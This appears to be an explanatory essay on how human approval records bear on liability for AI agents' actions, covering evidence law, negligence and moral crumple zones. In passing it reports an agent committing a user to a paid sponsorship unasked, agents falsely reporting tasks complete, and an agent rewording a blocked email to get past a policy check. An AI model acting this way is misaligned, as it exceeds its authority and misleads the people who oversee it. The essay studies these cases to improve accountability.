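# What a record of human approval must show before liability for an AI agent's action can be assigned

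## What an approval record is and what it has to prove

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as paying an invoice or sending an email. Organisations that use agents often require a person to approve the riskier actions. The agent proposes an action, the person accepts or rejects it, and the software stores the answer. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a consumer version, OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026 and lets the company's agents pay merchants but requires a human to approve every purchase.

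The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent into use and gives it access to tools and data. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent product, and it often supplies the deployer. The approver is the person who accepts or rejects an action before the agent takes it. The approval record is whatever anyone stores about that decision: who made it, when, what action it covered, and what information the approver had.

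When an AI agent's action causes harm, the deployer often cites the human approval. People then tend to confuse whether the deployer is liable at all with whether the person who clicked "approve" should share the fault. An approval can greatly affect the approver's share of the fault while hardly affecting the deployer's liability.

### A payment of 48,000 euros

In an invented case, a manufacturing company runs a payment agent bought from a software vendor. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and prepares the payments. It proposes to pay a 48,000-euro invoice from a regular supplier. A finance clerk looks at the proposal on a screen and clicks "approve". The money goes to an account that does not belong to the supplier. The agent's log records the click in one line, with the clerk's user name, the time, the invoice number and the word "approved".

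That line fits several quite different afternoons. The screen may have displayed the wrong account number and the clerk missed it. It may have displayed only the supplier's name and the amount, so that the clerk had no account number to check. The agent may have changed the account after the click. Or a colleague may have used the clerk's computer. Fault falls differently in each case, and the log line is the same in all of them. To tell them apart, a record would have to establish up to five facts:

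1. This person approved.
2. The person had authority to approve.
3. The approval covered these exact action details, meaning the values that fix what an action does, such as payee, account number and amount.
4. The person had the information, time and power to judge the proposal.
5. The approval governed what the agent then did.

The log ties the click to a user account, which does not by itself show that the clerk made it. Lawyers deal with this in two steps, authentication and attribution. Authentication means showing that a record is what the party offering it says it is, here a genuine extract from the agent's log. Attribution means treating an act or an electronic signature as that of a particular person or firm. An extract can be genuine without showing whose act it records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs an example in which an email is sent from an account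 that the agent and a person could both have used, and the available records do not show which of them sent it.

Even if the clerk did click, the company's rules might cap a clerk's approvals at 10,000 euros, and the log line doesn't show whether the clerk stayed within that limit. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) observes that many systems produce logs but fewer preserve an answer to the question "who was allowed to do what under which authority?" The system it describes stores the requester, the owner of the policy, the final authority and, where receipts exist, the chain of approvers. A grant is better evidence. It is a permission that states what the agent may do, and a system outside the agent issues and logs it. If the clerk did exceed a limit, the company is partly responsible too, since its software accepted the click.

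In Zhao's main example, the result depends on the details of the action. A firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy more exactly requires that, before an attachment goes out, a signed-in person has approved a grant naming the recipient and the file. An email sent on 4 March meets this policy. The firm's authorization server, which issues grants, logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and the same digital fingerprint of the file. On 6 March the agent emails another attachment to a press address. The log has a confirmation from the agent's chat window under the user's account, but the server's complete log has no matching grant, so the email breaks the policy. Zhao adds that this does not show that the user didn't intend to send it.

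The clerk's click has the same weakness as the click in the chat window. It shows that the clerk approved an invoice number, but not which account the clerk agreed to pay. Outsiders may have even less information. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised.

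Approving a task is different from approving a particular commitment, and the difference has already cost someone money. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao's crucial question is whether the sponsorship was ever part of a shared plan, or only a step the agent chose without proposing it to Heyneman. Yao wants courts to look for the answer in the log of the interaction between user and agent.

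Even a record with the clerk's name, spending limit and the full account number would not show whether the clerk was in a position to judge the payment. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that authorisation requires not only a signature but also access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective chance to alter, limit or refuse the action. The screen may not have flagged that the supplier's bank details had changed since last month, or the clerk may have had two hundred payments to clear before five o'clock. The click may then be nominal review, a human approval without real examination of the decision. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this more likely.

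Records can capture some of this. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, creates records that can show what information the system presented to each participant. A log could also record the time between display and click. But Zhao notes that neither a confirmation nor a grant shows what the person understood, and this remains true even when every other record is present. A clerk who is blamed for the error despite having had no real chance to catch it is in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the position of a person held responsible for a system they had little control over.

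The record also has to show what happened after the click. That evidence usually comes from the harness, the software that runs the agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. Because the harness may be what failed, it helps to have an independent record of the same event, made by a party or system that the agent and its operator do not control. In the payment case, the bank's data show which account received the 48,000 euros. If the clerk approved a different account, the approval did not govern the payment.

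A digitally signed log cannot replace the bank's data. Signatures protect the log's integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the stored entries, but its completeness, meaning that no event is missing, needs separate proof. In Zhao's example, a signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent modifies the content, and a human approves the second attempt. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy.

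An approval can also cover a payment for something the user did not want. Wagman imagines a user who gives an agent a 5,000-dollar budget for a family holiday, and the agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman writes that a signature can prove this authorisation but not that the agent interpreted the user's preferences correctly.

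### How much proof is enough

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that connects the initiating request, the scope of permission, the relevant policy, the tool call, the data touched, the time, and any validation or escalation. Few disputes will have a record this complete, and a civil court does not require one. In English civil cases, a fact is proved if it is more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities. American courts call the usual civil standard the preponderance of the evidence. The clerk's testimony, a screenshot of the approval page or the company's training manual can supply facts missing from a log.

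Auditors can hold an approval record to a stricter standard than judges can. Nian and colleagues show that a single missing field can make it impossible to decide whether an agent complied with a rule, however many other events the log contains. An auditor may report that the question can't be decided, but a judge has to decide the case anyway, and a party's failure to prove a fact it needed to prove counts against it. If the company argues that the clerk saw the wrong account number and ignored it, the company will usually have to prove what was on the screen, so gaps in the log will hurt the company more than the clerk.

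### Who can be liable, and on what basis

The agent itself cannot be held liable. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission of England and Wales, explains that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that US law is the same on this point, and California now bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence. The parties who could be liable are therefore the clerk, the company, the vendor of the payment agent and the developer of the underlying model.

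In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It sets out the possible claims and concludes that existing law can generally deal with AI harms. The statement does not bind courts, and very few AI liability cases have reached them.

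Contract is the first place to look when deciding who bears the loss. The company in the example still owes the supplier 48,000 euros regardless of who approved the payment, because sending money to a stranger's account does not ordinarily discharge the debt. The company's contract with its vendor will usually settle which of those two carries the loss. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that contract is generally the "primary basis" for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. However, such terms "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to a law firm's analysis summarised in Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

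Without a contract, the main claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused foreseeable harm. Causation starts with the "but for" test, under which the claimant must show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the payment case, the clerk could have been careless by not reading the account number, the company by letting an agent act on emailed changes of bank details, and the vendor by designing a screen that hid them. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) notes that the taskforce's examples of negligent use include failing to supervise an AI or verify its output.

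The defence that nobody could have predicted this particular error is weak. *AI and the Law* explains that the exact mechanism need not be foreseeable if the harm was a foreseeable risk of the activity. The taskforce, in the passage that Freshfields quotes, thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. But courts are slower to compensate purely financial loss in negligence than injury or damage to property, which means many payment disputes are argued in contract instead.

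An employer is also liable for wrongs its employees commit, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This is called vicarious liability. The American version covers only torts committed within the scope of employment (Geistfeld, 2024), and approving invoices is plainly within a finance clerk's job. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, since it is not a person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who acts wrongfully while using it. Suppose the company pays bills for clients and the 48,000 euros belonged to one of them. If the company proves that its clerk was careless, it also proves much of the client's case against the company itself.

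Product liability is strict, so the claimant must show that a defect caused the damage but need not show carelessness. In England it will rarely help with claims over an AI agent's action. Whittaker explains that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 currently covers AI only inside physical products such as robots, and that pure software is unlikely to count as "goods". The Act covers injury and damage to private property, but not a company's lost money.

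A regulator can act on a breach of a regulatory duty, such as a missing safeguard, even if nobody was harmed. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that high-risk systems keep automatic logs and that the people overseeing them be able to understand the systems' limitations. Zhao reports that these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for certain regulated products. They would probably not cover an agent that pays a company's own invoices.

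### What the click can still change

The company owes the supplier with or without an approval, and a person's approval at the end of a carelessly designed payment process does not make that process careful. The approval matters later, when the parties argue over how much each of them pays.

Suppose the company sues the vendor for the 48,000 euros. The court finds that the vendor's screen was badly designed, but also that the clerk should have spotted the new account number. The clerk's carelessness counts as the company's own, so if the court puts a quarter of the responsibility on the company, the company recovers 36,000 euros. English lawyers call this contributory negligence, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that commercial users are more likely than others to face such a finding.

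American rules can be much harsher. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a loss of 100,000 dollars. A victim with 1 percent of the fault recovers 99,000 dollars under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence, which a few states keep. Where defendants are jointly and severally liable, the victim may collect the whole 99,000 dollars from a defendant with only 1 percent of the fault. A log entry that supports a very small share of blame can therefore change who bears a large loss.

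Approval is also evidence of care. Enyo Law explains that, under the taskforce's statement, liability for autonomous acts depends partly on the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised. A working approval step is a form of supervision. But the approval log can hurt the company if it shows that clerks routinely approved payments within two seconds and no manager asked why. Zhao points out that, for regulators too, a log of confirmations is no evidence that overseers understood the system's limitations or stayed aware of automation bias.

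The record may matter most when the deployer tries to recover its loss from a supplier. Some duties are non-delegable, such as a hospital trust's duty to its patients. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) explain in *New tech, old law* that a deployer under such a duty cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect, but can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. In the payment case, a record proving that the agent changed the account after the click would give the company a strong claim against its vendor, while one proving that the correct warning was on the screen would give the vendor a strong defence.

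Contract terms may defeat a liability claim before anyone examines the approval record. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes application developers and deployers as the "squeezed middle", more exposed to negligence claims than the makers of foundation models and not always able to pass the risk back to them. The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), complains that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot the risk.

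Insurance depends on much the same facts. Wagman writes that there is no rule yet for who bears the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but departs from what the user wanted. He proposes settling this in advance, for example by asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Insurers can price a risk once it is clear who carries it. A policy may also make cover conditional on a human check before payment, and the company then needs the approval record to make its claim.

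## The moral crumple zone and the conditions for fair blame

In the payment case, the clerk was the last person who could have stopped the 48,000 euros from leaving. That makes the clerk easy to blame, though not necessarily fairly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator is often held responsible, even if they had little control over what the system did.

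Elish, an anthropologist, named the moral crumple zone after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology, which people go on seeing as faultless. Elish also writes that operators tend to become "liability sponges", taking on responsibility when it is unclear who else should carry it. The abstract of an earlier version, in University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* (2016), uses the two phrases together and adds that a human can end up in this position by accident or intention.

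### Elish's accident cases

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and the water around the core drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators' instruments suggested there was too much water, so they switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

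Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. Workers had also tested the valves and documented the tests under instructions that cut corners to save the managers time and money. A company can likewise shape its approval records by deciding what the clerk must tick and how long that may take.

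Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling it. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. French investigators listed several causes, including the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

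Elish's clearest evidence that a person can remain responsible after control has moved to a machine also comes from aviation. Computers now do most of the flying, but a decades-old American regulation still makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does and the plane still crashes, only the pilot can have malfunctioned under those rules. A payment agent that displays a proposal and waits for a click could similarly meet its specification even if the clerk couldn't understand what was on the screen.

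Elish's example closest to an approval click is Tesla's 2015 proposal to have drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by clicking the turn signal. She also discusses the operator of the Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

Elish uses a historical method, comparing what happened in each accident with what officials and the press said about it. This is a good way to show that blame can fall on people who had little control, and how that happens. It can't show how often it happens, because she picked famous accidents in which the public blamed the operators. It also can't show that courts make the same mistake. Elish says that her subject is cultural perceptions of blame, mainly American ones, and that legal theories of liability are beyond her scope. She suggests that these perceptions may influence formal proceedings, but she doesn't test this.

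She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong series of commands, the machine released radiation while indicating that it had not. The lawsuits and the press targeted the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already assigned the fault, and that the technician could not see the malfunction. If she is right about the timing, good records made at the time could protect an approver by revealing the other causes early.

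### When nobody is to blame

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, also starts from the idea that fair blame requires control, but he concludes that sometimes nobody has enough of it. He holds that a responsible person knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, and so takes on control along with responsibility. If the machine keeps learning after delivery, the manual no longer gives the operator that control. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer wrote a suitable algorithm. The vehicle based its decision on data it collected after landing.

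Matthias considers human sign-off only in a footnote, where he calls it "the trivial solution". His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were available to verify every diagnosis, he writes, nobody would need the machine. He underestimates how attractive sign-off would become. Approving an invoice takes less time than processing one, so a company can save money by automating the processing even if a clerk approves every invoice. The company saves more as the check gets shorter, but a very short check gives the clerk little of the knowledge that Matthias thinks blame requires.

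Matthias's argument works better for moral blame than for legal liability, although he mostly treats the two together. The company in the payment case owes its supplier the money whether or not anyone could have predicted the agent's mistake. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for preventing a responsibility gap, writing mainly about weapons. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how its use may affect the world, and to understand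 that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. In one of their examples, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only one part of the condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. A payment agent could easily produce the same split. The vendor's engineers might know that the agent accepts new bank details from an email, while the clerk, who expects to answer for mistakes, believes that the agent has verified the details.

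For the misdirected payment, Elish would look for people who had more control than the clerk, such as the manager who set the workload or the designer of the screen. Matthias would ask whether anyone could have predicted what the agent did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the company and its vendor had made sure somebody understood the agent and knew they would answer for it. The first two diagnoses can both be true, since Elish writes that operators absorb responsibility precisely when gaps arise, but they call for different evidence. A manager's emails about processing targets would support Elish's diagnosis, while test results showing that the vendor had seen the same error before would count against Matthias's.

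### What the approver was there to do

Blame also depends on what job the approver had. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that policymakers often require a human in an automated decision without saying what for. They list nine roles the human might have, including correcting the system's mistakes, acting as a backstop when it breaks down, giving reasons for its decisions, and protecting the dignity of the people affected. The other five are carrying liability or censure, standing as proof that something has been done, slowing the process down, keeping a job in human hands, and connecting the system to its users. One person often fills several of these roles.

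A company might add an approval step to slow payments down and then, after a loss, describe the clerk as the person who checked them. It is easy to swap these roles because, as Crootof and colleagues point out, someone who corrects errors is often also the last person able to affect the outcome, which makes them a natural person to hold accountable. An approval record is therefore much more useful with a job description written before the dispute. If the clerk's written task was to confirm that an invoice matched an order, it is hard to blame the clerk for missing a change of bank account.

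Even people whose job is to catch errors may let many through. Crootof and colleagues report that Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. Its accusations were wrong 93 percent of the time without human involvement and 44 percent of the time with a human reviewer. Part of that difference may reflect which cases reached a reviewer, since the figures don't come from an experiment. But the error rate with a reviewer was high enough that human review in Michigan did not establish that an accusation was sound.

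### Four conditions and the records that could show them

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions for effective oversight. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve. Self-control means being able to decide on any available course of action and follow it through. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly, which here is to reduce risk. All four come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

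Applied to the clerk, the conditions point to records that a one-line approval log would not contain:

| Condition | What the clerk needed | Records that could help show it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A "reject" button that really stopped payments, and the authority to use it | What happened after earlier rejections; the clerk's approval limits |
| Epistemic access | The account number, a warning that it had changed, and the training to see why that mattered | A copy of the screen the clerk saw; training records; faults the vendor had disclosed |
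| Self-control | Enough time and attention to check | Length of the queue, time spent on each approval, hours worked, deadlines |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to stop wrong payments | Questions the clerk raised about earlier payments; targets or bonuses that rewarded speed |

A "reject" button is weak evidence that the human had causal power. Sterz and colleagues exclude what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a procedure in which everyone ignores the human's input. A year of approvals without a rejection could mean that the agent was very accurate, that nobody read the proposals, or that rejecting one achieved nothing. Sterz and colleagues also note that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may hold back from overriding it. If the clerk had to write a page to reject a payment but only press one key to approve it, the clerk would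 probably approve more payments.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make someone morally responsible, and that effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. More than one party can meet the three conditions for responsibility, so the clerk and the company can both be responsible for the same payment.

*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) uses a shorter test, under which the people who answer for an organisation's results need both room for discretion and an aversion to punishment. According to the paper, people in a moral crumple zone have only the aversion to punishment. It is easy to prove that a clerk could lose their job over a bad payment, but harder to prove that the clerk had discretion. Most of the records in the table bear on discretion.

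None of this is a legal test, and Sterz and colleagues warn against using their definition of responsibility as one. The law can be stricter. English negligence law, for example, holds a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver. A clerk who lacked the training to recognise a suspicious change of account might be morally blameless and still be found negligent in court. That lack of training would also be evidence against the company that gave the clerk the job.

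### Approvers who could have said no

One worry about the concept of a moral crumple zone is that it can be used to excuse people who had real authority and neglected to use it. Some approvers have the right information, enough time and a working "reject" button, and they click "approve" anyway. If they can all claim to be victims of the system, there is little point in requiring human approval.

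Elish writes that when the stall warning first sounded on Flight 447, the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. She attributes their failure to confusing alarms, the design of the controls, and skills that fade when automation does most of the flying. These are good explanations, but explaining a mistake doesn't always excuse it, and Elish doesn't say how little control an operator must have before blame becomes unfair.

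The conditions in Sterz and colleagues provide part of that measure. Suppose the clerk saw a clear warning about the new account, had the authority to reject the payment and an hour to investigate, but approved it to leave early. The clerk had causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and lacked only fitting intentions, so the clerk is morally responsible. The moral crumple zone doesn't cover this case, because Elish defines it by the operator's limited control.

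Ignorance isn't always an excuse. The idea of tracing comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to a pilot whose collision-avoidance system leaves no way to avoid a crash. The pilot may be responsible if a proper check beforehand would have revealed the problem. If the pilot did everything properly, responsibility may trace back to the engineers, inspectors and mechanics the pilot depends on. By the same reasoning, a clerk who doesn't know about a problem because they skipped the training or switched off the alerts can't use that ignorance as an excuse. A court would need records from well before the approval to use this argument fairly.

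Responsibility is harder to judge when approval has become a habit. After approving thousands of correct payments, the clerk may have stopped reading account numbers. Sterz and colleagues mention this kind of "learned carelessness" and say that it could be a failure of self-control or a sign that the person's intentions no longer fit the job. The difference matters because, on their definition, a clerk without self-control isn't morally responsible, while a clerk with poor intentions is. They don't decide between the two explanations, and an investigator couldn't do so from a log of quick approvals.

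Evidence about the employer may be more helpful here. The company could have warned its clerks about automation bias, or slipped known bad invoices into the queue to see who caught them. If it did neither, it shares the responsibility however one describes the clerk's habit. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, adds that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions, but can make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating. The employer is therefore partly responsible even for an approver's intentions.

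### Agents that act all day

The clerk has had only one payment to approve so far, but agents can take dozens of actions an hour. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that approving actions one by one can't work as the main form of oversight. Their example is an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence, drafting replies, scheduling meetings and declining requests. If the leader reviewed every action properly, there would be little reason to have the agent. If she only checked overall patterns now and then, she could miss harm until it was done. Over a week, the agent might keep pushing aside students' requests for supervision without any single decision looking wrong.

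Baum and colleagues want the person who approves an agent's actions to do more of the work in advance. She would specify the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the situations in which it must ask for her approval. She would approve individual actions only in those situations. Afterwards she would inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions.

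This makes the person who wrote the instructions morally answerable for the results, even without being at fault, because that person had an earlier chance to take precautions. It doesn't by itself create a legal duty to pay. In the payment case, the finance manager who decided when the agent had to ask for approval would owe an explanation even if that decision was reasonable. The record would need to contain the instructions in force on the day, their earlier versions, and some sign that the manager had looked at the results in order to hold the manager to this. Baum and colleagues say that setting rules and keeping logs only as a formality doesn't meet the obligation. A million machine-readable justifications that no human can read would fail their test even if all of them were correct.

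The agent's own account of its actions is poor evidence for this purpose. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends replacing agents' self-reports with records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time, and treating these as the only source of truth. Relying only on these records goes too far when the clerk's understanding is in dispute, because they cannot show what the clerk understood.

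*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* also uses "moral crumple zone", but in nearly the opposite sense to Elish's. It describes a risk that people will treat the agent as something that decides and understands, so that responsibility shifts from every human to the software. It proposes placing all responsibility on the people who configure the agent. Tschider, in *Humans Outside the Loop*, likewise proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Placing all of it on the people who configure the agent would protect a clerk who never had a real chance to catch the error, but it would also excuse a clerk who saw the warning and approved the action anyway because they wanted to go home.

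Some agents may be impossible to oversee properly, however carefully someone writes their instructions. Baum and colleagues think there is then an obligation to hold off on using them. The most important approval for such an agent is the decision to deploy it, and the record should show who made that decision and what they knew about the agent's limits.

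## Evidence law: admitting an electronic approval and tying it to a person

Before a court can ask whether the clerk had a fair chance to catch the wrong account number, someone has to get the log line admitted as evidence and persuade the court that the clerk made the click. Both steps are fairly easy. Many of the rules date from around 2000, when legislators set the requirements low because they worried that courts would refuse to recognise business done by computer. The rules work well for establishing who clicked and when, but they help much less in establishing what the person looked at first.

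### Whose click it was

The main text in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law for states to adopt. Every state except New York had adopted it by 2021, some with changes to the wording, according to DLA Piper (2021). New York has its own statute.

Under the Act's attribution rule, in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 9*, a signature belongs to whoever made it. The parties can prove who that was in any way, including by showing how well the login system keeps other people out. The company could show that logging in takes a password and a code sent to the clerk's phone. The clerk could answer with a door record showing that they had left the building at four o'clock, or with evidence that the whole team shared one password. According to the drafters' official comments, the strength of a security procedure affects how much weight the evidence gets,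 so a weak login makes the log line less convincing but doesn't disqualify it. Under the same comments, a click is a signature if the person meant to sign by it, and with an anonymous click "issues of proof will be paramount".

Once the company has shown that the clerk clicked, the effect of the click depends on the context and on anything the parties agreed. The clerk may have signed to confirm that the invoice matched an order or that the bank details were right. Under the statute, which of these the clerk confirmed depends on the surrounding evidence, such as the wording on the button and the clerk's written duties.

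It is easier to bind the company to a transaction than to hold the clerk responsible for it. According to the drafters' comments, a person's acts include those of their human agents and those of an "electronic agent, i.e., the tool". If a firm's computer automatically orders goods when stock runs low, the order is the firm's. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Under a statute like this, Sebastian Heyneman could not have got out of the Davos sponsorship just because he was asleep when his agent agreed to it. A company can therefore be bound by a contract whether or not a clerk approved it.

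The Act doesn't cover bank transfers, which in the US come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a bank and a business customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment order generally counts as the customer's even if nobody at the customer authorised it. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the fraud did not come through its own staff or systems. In an American version of the payment case, the bank would care mostly about whether the order passed the agreed check, and much less about who clicked on the agent's screen.

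The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds little on attribution. It stops courts from rejecting a signature just because it is electronic, and it defines a signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. It also accepts contracts made by electronic agents, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound, but courts must look to other law to decide whether it is.

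The EU's eIDAS regulation, which has applied since 2016 and was amended in 2024, recognises three grades of electronic signature. An ordinary signature is any electronic data that a person attaches to or associates with other data to sign, so the clerk's click could qualify. Under Article 25, a court can't refuse to consider a signature merely because it is electronic or falls short of the top grade. An advanced signature must identify the signer, be uniquely linked to them, rely on signing data that they can, with a high level of confidence, keep under their sole control, and make any later change to the signed data detectable. A qualified signature is an advanced one that also uses a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider, and it has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature.

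A signature's grade mainly affects how hard it is to deny. In Germany, for example, a qualified signature that passes verification is treated as genuine unless the other side proves facts that raise serious doubt about who made the declaration. If the approval were a plain click, the company would have to prove much more itself.

Even a qualified signature protects only the data that the person signed. If the clerk signs a file containing only the invoice number, the agent can change the account number afterwards and the signature will still verify. Including the payee, amount and account number in the signed file makes such changes detectable. Under eIDAS, only human beings sign, and companies use electronic seals instead. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and come from the company named. A sealed log from the vendor would be good evidence that the entry came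 from the vendor's system, but it wouldn't identify the clerk.

### Getting the log line before an American court

A party offering a record in a US federal court first has to authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For computer output, a witness can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. The company could call the manager who runs its payment software.

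Since December 2017 a written certificate has usually been enough to authenticate such a record. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which a qualified person normally verifies by comparing the digital fingerprints of the copy and the original. Matching fingerprints show that the copy is the same as what was on the server at the time of copying, but not that the harness recorded events accurately.

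The official note to Rule 902(13) gives an example close to the payment case. A plaintiff suing for defamation obtains a certificate showing that a printout of a webpage is authentic. The defendant can still argue that somebody else posted the statement. Likewise, the clerk could accept that the log is genuine but deny clicking.

The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that its content is true. American courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. But under the rule, only a person can make a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a marker and coordinates. The court held that the marker was not hearsay if the program had placed it automatically, but would have been if a person had placed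 and labelled it by hand. By that reasoning, the time in the log is not hearsay because the harness recorded it automatically.

The word "approved" is usually not hearsay either, because it matters as the clerk's act of giving approval, which lawyers call a verbal act. But if the screen made the clerk tick a box reading "I have checked the bank details", the tick is a claim about what the clerk did, and it is hearsay if the company offers it to prove that the clerk checked them.

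A court would probably admit the tick anyway. Rule 803(6), the business-records exception, admits a record that someone with knowledge made at or near the time, if the business regularly keeps such records as part of its activities. The other side can have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was made is untrustworthy. Logs fit the exception better than later explanations do. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to treat a train driver's statement about an accident as a record made in the regular course of business, because it was useful mainly for litigation, not for running a railway. For the same reason, a court could exclude a memo that the finance manager wrote after the 48,000 euros disappeared.

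The company needs a hearsay exception only when it offers its own record. If the vendor offers the tick against the company, the rules treat it as the company's own statement, since an employee made it about a matter within their job. The tick can also be used against the clerk. Admitting the tick doesn't establish that it is true, because a clerk will tick the box for every payment if the software won't release any payment without it.

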